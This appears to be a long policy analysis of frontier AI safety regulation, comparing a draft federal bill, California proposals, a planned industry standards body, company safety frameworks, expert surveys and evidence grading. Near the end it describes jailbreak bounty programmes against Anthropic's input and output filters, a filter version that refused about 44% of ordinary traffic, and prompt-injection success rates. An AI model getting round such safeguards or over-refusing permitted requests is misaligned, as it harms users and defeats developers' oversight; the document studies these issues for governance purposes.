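|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Recommendations | Private early draft |
| Who chooses the measures? | Each developer | Each developer, above a minimum set by the state | Apparently each developer, in a safety plan |
| Is outside evaluation compulsory? | No | Yes, by state-licensed evaluators | Yes, by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce |
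| Who can stop a model in an emergency? | The law gives no such power | State officials, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |

Anthropic's draft is stricter than SB 53 on outside evaluation. Evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the government. The draft differs most from the California report in how it handles emergencies. Under the report's proposal, an emergency order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could suspend a model. The danger would also have to be foreseeable and near-term, threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.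 All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend the model.

There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because officials may overreact and a shutdown could cut off millions of users. But a fast-moving cyberattack could do most of its damage before a hearing. The draft also seems narrower than Dario Amodei's public call for regulators to be able to stop a model that fails independent testing.

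The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are three of the main subjects of California's laws, and the November report would strengthen the state's rules on all three. Anthropic's position is therefore hard to label as for or against regulation. It told CalMatters that it was encouraged by the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation, but its own draft could prevent states from making rules on that subject. A single national rule would be easier for companies to follow, but its value for safety would depend on whether it was at least as strict as the state laws it replaced.

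The same small group of people also appears on several sides of these debates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who gave Anthropic's response to the report, earlier co-led the expert group behind SB 53 and helped write *Trust but Verify*. Ziosi discloses Cuéllar's move to Anthropic, one contributor's move to OpenAI and another's to the state office that receives incident reports, which is good practice. Because of this overlap, agreement between a company, an expert group and a government is weaker evidence for a measure than it looks, although the moves don't show that anyone softened a recommendation.

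### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would write standards without a legislature or an agency. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a US organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

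Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively chosen the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The most detailed account of its planned work is 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report. The authority would:

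- support third-party testing before models are released
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments
- certify auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Department of Commerce already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

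### What the plan takes from financial regulation

The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. It has real power because firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and publishes its proposed rules for comment, and most of them need the agency's approval.

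The planned AI body would copy FINRA's funding and expertise but not this supervision. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan had not set out any enforcement powers. Without them, a company could leave as soon as a standard became expensive, and the founders could drop a measure without asking anyone. In July, when the White House still seemed likely to take part, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on its design.

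The companies originally wanted federal oversight as well. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but in 李's account the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Zuckerberg and Huang have no obvious way to block this private arrangement.

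### Objections to the authority

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Cohere competes with all three founders, so he has an interest in the outcome. His concern is still fair, because a rule that requires expensive testing costs a small developer proportionally more than it costs Google. Some people in the industry also worry that developers of open-source models will have little say in the standards.

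The plan's first round of assessments would probably exclude Meta and many open-source developers, although the authority could include them once their models became capable enough. That reduces the immediate burden on competitors, but the founders' authority would set the benchmarks that determine which of them it covers later. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

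Bill Gates doubts that self-regulation is enough for AI. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more cynical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern without solving the problem. The Forum already includes all three founders of the new authority and publishes on safety frameworks, so the authority would have to do something the Forum doesn't. Certifying auditors is the most promising option. If a company could lose its certified status after a bad audit, customers and insurers might care about the result.

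The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026. On 4 December, executives from all three attended a reception at Buckingham Palace for the Dumfries House Principles, industry-backed guidelines that King Charles helped bring about. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one principle is that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The guidelines are not meant to shape future regulation. Companies could agree to the guidelines quickly because, like the ethics principles of the 2010s, they do not specify what a developer has to do.

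## Which measures the documents include

In December 2025, METR compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies and counted the measures the companies had promised. Saeri and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group MIT FutureTech, counted the measures proposed in 13 documents by governments, legislators, researchers and campaigners. No document appears in both sets.

### Nine elements in 12 company frameworks

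METR looked for nine elements in each framework and published the passages it relied on. It first compared frameworks in August 2024, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed ones, so its categories may suit those three best.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
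| Process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

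Full elicitation means trying hard to get a model's best performance during a test, for example by training it further, giving it tools or removing its tendency to refuse. Without it, testers can underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. Magic, a company that builds coding models, and xAI set capability thresholds but did not commit to full elicitation. One of their models could therefore score below a threshold only because the testers didn't get its best performance.

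Some of the most common elements are very broad. Under accountability, for example, METR counts a governance board at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The board oversees G42's most advanced models and investigates breaches of the framework. METR also counts Cohere's rule that its chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is ready.

The 12 companies are also a favourable sample, because they had all published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six of the 20 companies in the Seoul commitments that had still not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not joined the commitments or published a framework.

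### How Microsoft and Nvidia word a pause

METR counts Microsoft and Nvidia among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods improve enough. Nvidia writes that early detection of risks should go with "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

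Microsoft commits to pausing, gives a reason for doing so, and explains when the pause would end. It still decides for itself whether it can mitigate a risk, but an outsider could accuse it of breaking the promise. Nvidia only describes having a way to pause and doesn't define when a pause is necessary, so it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach.

Google DeepMind is also among the eight, but the passages METR quotes give examples of when a risk is acceptable enough for development to continue, and readers have to infer that the company would otherwise stop.

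### What has changed since the count

METR's count included version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's *Published company policies* has since listed version 3.1, and Anthropic is now on version 3.3. The passage METR quoted on pausing training comes from version 2.2, which Anthropic wrote before it made its commitment depend on competitors.

Other companies may have moved in the same direction. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. These are four of the eight companies in METR's count. If the other four companies' frameworks are unchanged, a new count would fall between four and eight, depending on whether weakened commitments are included.

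A company can also weaken its framework without affecting METR's count. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In September the company replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and gave no figure. It also replaced the names of its three councils with "appropriate governance function". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear justification for these changes. METR's December count used the newer versions and still included both companies among those with capability thresholds.

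### 831 measures from 13 documents

Saeri and colleagues recorded every item in their 13 documents that met their definition of a measure. They grouped the measures from four documents, tested the groups on new material, and revised them until they had 23 subcategories. Sixteen items did not fit any subcategory, including "avoiding hype" and giving evidence to policymakers.

| Subcategory | Measures | Documents (of 13) |
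|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Monitoring after release | 50 | 9 |
| Risk disclosure | 44 | 11 |
| Security of models and infrastructure | 32 | 11 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |
| Conflict-of-interest protections | 8 | 3 |

Conflict-of-interest protections are rules meant to stop financial interests from overriding safety, such as limits on the size of a person's stake in the company. The technical and security category, which includes alignment, has only 101 measures, compared with 714 across the other three categories, which cover governance, operating procedures and transparency.

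These numbers depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. NIST's Generative AI Profile supplied 203 measures and the UK government's guidance supplied 170, which together make up 45% of the database. The third draft of the European code supplied only 16, one for each of its safety commitments, although a single commitment can cover as much as dozens of NIST's suggested actions.

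The number of documents that cover a topic is a better guide to how widely people recommend it than the number of measures on that topic. Whistleblower protection has 10 measures and data governance has 57, yet each appears in seven of the 13 documents. The document count still overstates agreement, because some of the documents copied from others.

### What counting cannot show

The counts don't measure how important each measure is. Model alignment has one of the lowest counts, but Saeri and colleagues drew special attention to it because they consider it fundamental to preventing catastrophe. They also warned that their choice of categories affects the counts. Risk management, for example, overlaps with monitoring and disclosure, so different boundaries between categories would have produced a different ranking.

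The counts also do not show how many companies have adopted a measure. Staged deployment has only eight entries in the database, but Microsoft's framework lists phased release to trusted users among the measures the company already uses. Several other companies also release their models to selected users first.

Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether the measures work, what they cost, or how they affect one another. A company could adopt many measures from the largest subcategories and still miss the one that would have prevented a particular accident.

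### Scoring the same frameworks in more detail

METR also counted firm and vague promises alike. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure the difference. It scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. Each area makes up a quarter of the total score. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most.

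A researcher scored each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion from 0% to 100%. A framework that didn't mention the subject got 0%, one that covered it with important gaps got 50%, and commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores. SaferAI published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, which makes its judgements unusually easy to challenge.

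| Area | Anthropic (highest) | OpenAI | G42 | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all 12 | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 49% | 35% | 38% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

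The last column describes a hypothetical company that copies the best provision for each criterion from any of the 12 companies. It would score three times the median, so many companies could improve their frameworks without inventing new measures. It would still score only 54%, partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

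The two approaches differ most clearly on security for model weights. METR counts xAI as having this element, but SaferAI gave xAI 0% for its security measures because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon, which wrote almost three pages with details such as which encryption standards it uses, scored 74%.

The two teams sometimes disagree about whether a commitment exists. METR does not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. On SaferAI's criterion for putting development on hold, xAI shares the top score of 50% with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, although it wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. Microsoft's wording is firmer, but it scored 25% or less. SaferAI's detailed criteria reduce the judgement involved but don't remove it, and the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small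 to matter.

### What the highest and lowest scorers did differently

Anthropic did best on governance. The May 2025 version of its policy, which SaferAI scored, named an executive responsible for the policy and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role outside the board. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic also committed to checking whether a model needed new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of other improvements. It scored 100% for that schedule, while seven of the 12 companies got 10% or less.

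Cohere did not set capability thresholds and scored 0% for how it tests its models' capabilities. It also excluded the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously, arguing that the research was immature. Its framework deals mostly with problems its business customers might face, such as malware and illegal discrimination. Cohere explained more clearly than any other company how it ranks harms by likelihood and severity, and scored 75% for this. Its low total score therefore reflects both missing detail and a different idea of what a framework is for.

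All 12 companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

SaferAI did not test whether the commitments were adequate or whether companies kept them. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if it was far too high to catch a dangerous model. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results.

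### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they write. The institute, a campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators: ten on information sharing, nine on current harms, six on risk assessment, and four each on safety frameworks, governance and existential safety (preventing an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity).

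Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for safety frameworks was a B-, but the highest for existential safety was only a D+. eWeek notes that these scores do not certify that any particular model is safe to use.

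The overall score can also hide an important change. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). Its score rose slightly over the next 12 months, even though the company dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in that period. Improvements elsewhere may have offset this, or the panel may have given the pledge little weight. The indicators also change between editions, so small differences from year to year mean little.

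The choice of evidence affects the rankings too. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20%) because Meta described its threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, which also consider material such as published safety research, ranked Google DeepMind above Meta.

### How a scorecard becomes another checklist

Criteria for grading companies describe what a good company would do, so they are also a list of measures. Saeri and colleagues treated the 2024 edition of the AI Safety Index as such a list and took 87 measures from it, more than from any other document except those by NIST and the UK government.

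SaferAI's criteria come from the risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers. Many of the criteria also match practices that experts supported in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. A company that gets advice from the people who wrote the criteria has an advantage, though this doesn't mean they were lenient.

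The ranking depends on the weights as well as the criteria. If SaferAI had left out governance and averaged the other three areas, OpenAI would have come first with about 33% and Anthropic second with 29%. G42 would have dropped from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. There is a good case for including governance, since other dangerous industries rely on independent risk officers and auditors, but nobody has shown that it should count for exactly a quarter of the total.

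A scorecard can embarrass a company over what it leaves out, but it also gives companies a reason to write whatever earns points. SaferAI acknowledges this danger, and notes that on 16 of its 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five it considers most advanced. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to make promises because their models are weaker and they are unlikely to have to act on them.

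Some companies use their frameworks to defend choices that lowered their scores. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models "exploratory" and declines to set criteria for acceptable risk for them. Microsoft argues that thresholds described in words rather than numbers give it "important flexibility" while the science is still developing. That argument is reasonable for new risks, but thresholds without numbers give outsiders less to check.

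A numerical standard can still be lenient. SaferAI found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, but METR quotes an xAI rule that looks like one, which requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI also requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK before release, so a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass.

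## Expert surveys as evidence that a measure works

Drafters often ask experts whether a measure works. The harms that drafters most want to prevent are rare or have never happened, so nobody can compare the number of AI-assisted bioweapon attacks with and without a given safeguard. It also isn't always clear what a good result would look like. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held in May 2023, participants complained that the field lacked proper criteria for judging things like model audits. Drafters also work to deadlines, and surveys are quick. Schuett and colleagues collected all the responses to their survey in 13 days.

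These surveys record perceived effectiveness, meaning what informed people expect a measure to do. Measured effectiveness is the difference researchers find when they compare results with and without the measure. Expert opinion may be a good guide to measured effectiveness, but none of the four surveys described here checked this.

### How the surveys work

In an ordinary expert survey, researchers write a list of statements, pick people who know the subject, and ask each of them once. Schuett and colleagues chose sectors (mainly AI companies, academia and civil society), then organisations in each sector, then individuals. They invited 92 people, and 51 replied. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). Percentage agreement is the share who chose either of the top two answers.

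A Delphi survey has several rounds. After each round, the researchers show respondents how the group answered and what reasons people gave, without names, and respondents can change their ratings. Because of the anonymity, nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public, and the written reasons help people notice when they have misread a definition. Some respondents may still move towards the majority without being persuaded by the reasons.

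In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries this way for MIT FutureTech, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. On who is exposed to a risk and who should deal with it, they counted a consensus only if more than 60% of respondents chose the median rating on a five-point scale and at least 90% were within one point of it. For example, if the median is 4 and 15 out of 100 respondents choose 1 or 2, there is no consensus.

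*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a smaller Delphi survey by RAND, also with three rounds.

| Survey | Answers collected | Experts | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | 51 | Whether AI companies should adopt each of 50 practices |
| Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | 76 | Whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, and whether they are technically feasible |
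| Romanosky and colleagues (RAND) | January–February 2025 | 24 | How desirable and feasible 11 categories of law and policy are |
| Saeri, Graham and colleagues (MIT) | September–November 2025 | 272 | How severe 24 risks are, with and without "pragmatic" mitigation |

### Broad agreement in 2023 and 2024

Schuett and colleagues found that, on average, 85% of respondents supported each practice, and fewer than 5% of all ratings were negative. 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) supported seven of the practices. These were risk assessments, third-party audits and red teaming before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, restrictions on use, monitoring of released models, and internal review of research before publication. Only the proposal that a company notify other AI companies before it releases a powerful model lacked majority support. About 42% agreed with it, and most of the rest were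 neutral or didn't know.

The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had increased agreement, but they called this "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to find out which practices had broad support so that others could work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of the survey as a starting point, but the results are less useful to a drafter who has to choose between measures, because the experts endorsed nearly all of them. The median respondent also spent only 11 minutes on at least 30 statements, an average of at most 22 seconds each.

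Uuk and colleagues asked experts how effective 27 measures would be against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that incident reports and the sharing of security information would be effective. For third-party audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. For each risk, more than 60% also agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

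When respondents chose their ten preferred measures, more than 40% picked each of these three. But 40% is only slightly above average. If everyone picks ten of 27 measures, the average measure appears on 37% of the lists (10 ÷ 27).

The ratings also depend on a large assumption, because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to suppose that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent people oversaw it. There is a sensible case for this instruction, since without it some respondents would rate the measure itself and others its chances of becoming law. But it excludes many of the ways an audit can fail, such as when the auditor has too little time or poor access to the model. Experts might well give much lower ratings to audits as companies arrange them now.

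Six of this survey's 76 respondents (7.9%) came from industry, while 25 of the 51 respondents to the 2023 survey worked at leading AI companies. A sample with few company employees has less self-interest, but it also has fewer people who have tried to run these measures on a large model, which weakens the feasibility ratings. Respondents to both surveys favoured audits and incident reports, so support for those two measures doesn't seem to depend on how many respondents work at AI companies.

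### RAND's experts were less hopeful

The 24 US experts in the RAND survey were unsure whether most of the 11 categories of law and policy were desirable or feasible, and became more sceptical about feasibility by the final round. Romanosky and colleagues found that the two most promising categories were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising.

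A drafter could therefore cite one expert survey in favour of audits and another against them. Much of the conflict arises because the questions differed. Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should commission audits, and Uuk and colleagues asked whether audits would reduce risk if the law required them and everyone did their job. The RAND researchers asked about the legal requirement itself, and their respondents thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years. The same person could say yes to the first two questions and no to the third. However, RAND's respondents also doubted whether a requirement was desirable, so political feasibility doesn't explain the whole difference.

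The experts answered in early 2025, before California passed SB 53. The Illinois audit law shows that at least one state considers mandatory audits feasible. This is consistent with the RAND findings, since Romanosky and colleagues expected progress to come from states and voluntary efforts. They suggested well-designed disclosure programmes and legal "safe harbors", which protect researchers from legal action when they look for flaws.

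### Risk with and without mitigation

The MIT survey is the largest of the four, but its experts rated risks, not individual measures. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

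| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 17% | 7% |

The expected severity fell for all 24 risks, although each of them kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

These figures are experts' estimates of the effect of mitigation they only imagined, so they aren't evidence that mitigation nearly halves the biggest risks. The scenario described the efforts as cost-effective, which made lower estimates almost inevitable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people's answers. They accept that experts may have pictured different policies as a result. One person could have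 been thinking of compulsory licences for AI developers and another of better software security.

The biggest reductions were for risks with high initial estimates, and the researchers give three possible reasons. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or the estimates may have had further to fall. The survey data can't separate the three.

The estimates are also uncertain. Experts in a field often give higher odds to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used specialists anyway because they thought generalist forecasters would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. The severity scale also had a gap, since a loss of $50 billion was too big to count as severe and too small to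 count as catastrophic. The researchers describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and say they did not ask which measures work.

### What a gap of a few points means

Suppose 70% of 76 respondents call a measure effective. If they were a random sample from a large population of experts, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 76), or about 0.053. The 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or about 10 percentage points, so support among all experts could plausibly be from 60% to 80%.

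If 62% call a second measure effective, the eight-point gap is about six people. Because the same people rated both measures, the comparison depends on those who judged them differently. If 12 experts backed only the first measure and six backed only the second, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, even if experts as a whole rated both measures equally. The gap is therefore a poor reason to include the first measure in a document and leave out the second.

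The true uncertainty is larger, because none of these surveys used a random sample. Schuett and colleagues say that their list of invitees was probably biased towards experts they already knew, and that respondents may have differed from those who didn't answer. Experts in this field also read the same papers and often work at the same few places, so the 76 answers are not fully independent. If they carried only as much information as 38 independent answers, the margin would grow to about 15 points. The formula also doesn't account for the wording of the question.

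Luck is probably part of the reason the top measures rank so high. Rating 27 measures against four risks produces 108 percentages, and even with perfect random sampling, the true figure would fall outside the 95% margin of error for about five of them.

A large majority is much more reliable evidence than a ranking. In the 2023 survey, 41 of the 92 people invited did not reply. Even if all 41 had opposed third-party audits, 50 of the 92, or 54%, would still have been in favour. Schuett and colleagues argue that the 92 included a large share of the leading experts in a small field. Results from the smallest groups need the most caution, because one person in the RAND survey accounts for four percentage points and some of the risks in the MIT survey had only 34 raters.

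### What the surveys are good for

Surveys are good evidence of what experts agree on. When 50 of 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and charities say that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, a company can't easily dismiss the idea as fringe. A drafter can also use that support to argue for a measure before anyone has tested it.

Expert surveys can also show differences between groups. In the 2023 survey, AI company staff gave the practices a higher average rating (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16). But company staff gave lower ratings to some measures that would restrict their employers. They rated pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities at 1.4, compared with 1.9 from everyone else, and notifying governments before a release at 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics.

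These differences are weak evidence at best. None of the differences on single practices was statistically significant, and only 13 academics took part. The overall difference is also less certain than it looks, because Schuett and colleagues tested it by pooling all the individual ratings, which treats up to 50 answers from one person as if they came from 50 people.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues distinguish disagreement about who is exposed to a risk, which is mostly factual and could be settled with better data, from disagreement about who should deal with it, which depends on values and which more data may not resolve. Their respondents did largely agree that developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, bear most of the responsibility. That agreement supports writing safety documents for developers, but it doesn't help decide which measures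 to include.

### What the surveys leave out

The percentage of experts who agree that a measure would reduce risk shows how widely that view is held, but not how large they expect the reduction to be. Suppose that all of 100 experts think measure A would cut a risk by 2%, while 60 of them think measure B would halve it and 40 think B would do nothing. A drafter who goes by agreement alone would pick A, even though the average expected reduction is 2% for A and 30% for B.

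Respondents also can't rate a measure that isn't on the questionnaire. In the 2023 survey, monitoring released models had 98% support and isolating dangerous models had an average rating of 1.3, but neither is among the 27 measures in the later survey. Someone who reads only the later survey could conclude that experts didn't care about either. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include the practices their respondents proposed.

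Some people were involved in more than one of these surveys. Elie Alhajjar co-wrote the RAND report and is a contributing author of the MIT paper. Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh answered the 2023 survey and are contributing authors of the MIT paper. Many of the MIT paper's contributing authors took part in its survey as experts.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi survey on how effective and practical individual measures are. The survey would be most useful if the organisers asked for numerical estimates, such as how much a measure would lower the chance of a particular harm by a particular year. Researchers could later check some of these estimates against what happened, at least for common harms such as fraud, but they couldn't check a rating of "somewhat agree" in this way.

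## Experiments, field data and the standard of proof

Expert ratings can't replace tests of whether a measure works. Medicine has far more experience with such tests than AI safety does, and many medical organisations share a system for judging how much confidence to place in the results.

### How medicine grades evidence

The system is called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from the Australian government agency NHMRC, lists the World Health Organization (WHO) and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence among the bodies that treat GRADE as best practice.

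A panel using GRADE takes one outcome at a time, such as death within 30 days of an operation. As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, it then rates all the evidence on that outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, which compare groups that formed in some other way, start at low. The panel looks for five problems:

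- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- inconsistency between the results of different studies
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones the panel cares about
- imprecision, usually because a study had too few patients
- publication bias, when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished

Each problem can lower the rating by one or two levels. A panel can also raise the rating of observational studies, for example if the effect is very large. Doctors use insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and dialysis for terminal kidney failure, although *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future* points out that there are no randomised trials of either.

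GRADE still involves a lot of judgement. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* accepts that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently, but each has to show which problem changed the rating. GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, so a panel can recommend a cheap and harmless treatment on weak evidence as long as the panel says the evidence is weak.

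### Filters on what a model reads and writes

Developers can run proper experiments on some technical measures, such as removing dangerous material from training data. The best test of filters on a model's inputs and outputs is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Researchers put such filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered rewards to outsiders who could get past them.

Each tester received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the researchers had chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to all the questions. An AI grader checked how much harmful detail each answer contained. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and the researchers report that the filters held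 up against universal jailbreaks.

Few AI safety measures have faced this much hostile effort. But this version of the filters refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and hardly anyone would pay for a product that refuses so often. The programme also tested only a guarded model, so it can't show how much time the filters added to an attack.

Anthropic later tested a more efficient set of filters in a similar exercise with eight questions, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers needed a cutoff, but an answer that scored 45% as well would count as a failed attack and might still help someone.

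Drafters worry about an attack that kills many people, and a jailbreak is far short of that. An attacker seeking one weapon might need only two or three good answers, and could also use another developer's model. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimate that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Users can modify these models without the developer's oversight, including by disabling their safeguards.

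By GRADE's criteria, Anthropic's study is fairly direct evidence that the company's filters stop universal jailbreaks, although Anthropic was testing its own product. The study would probably rate very low as evidence that filters prevent attacks, mainly because it is indirect evidence of that.

### From test scores to harm

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of current safeguards is often uncertain and varies over time and between uses. One of their examples is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Developers report that the success rate has fallen slightly over time, but attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time.

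If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance of success over ten tries would mean about 7% per try, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. A developer could report that its model resists 93% of attacks, even though an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures don't account for real attackers learning from their failures.

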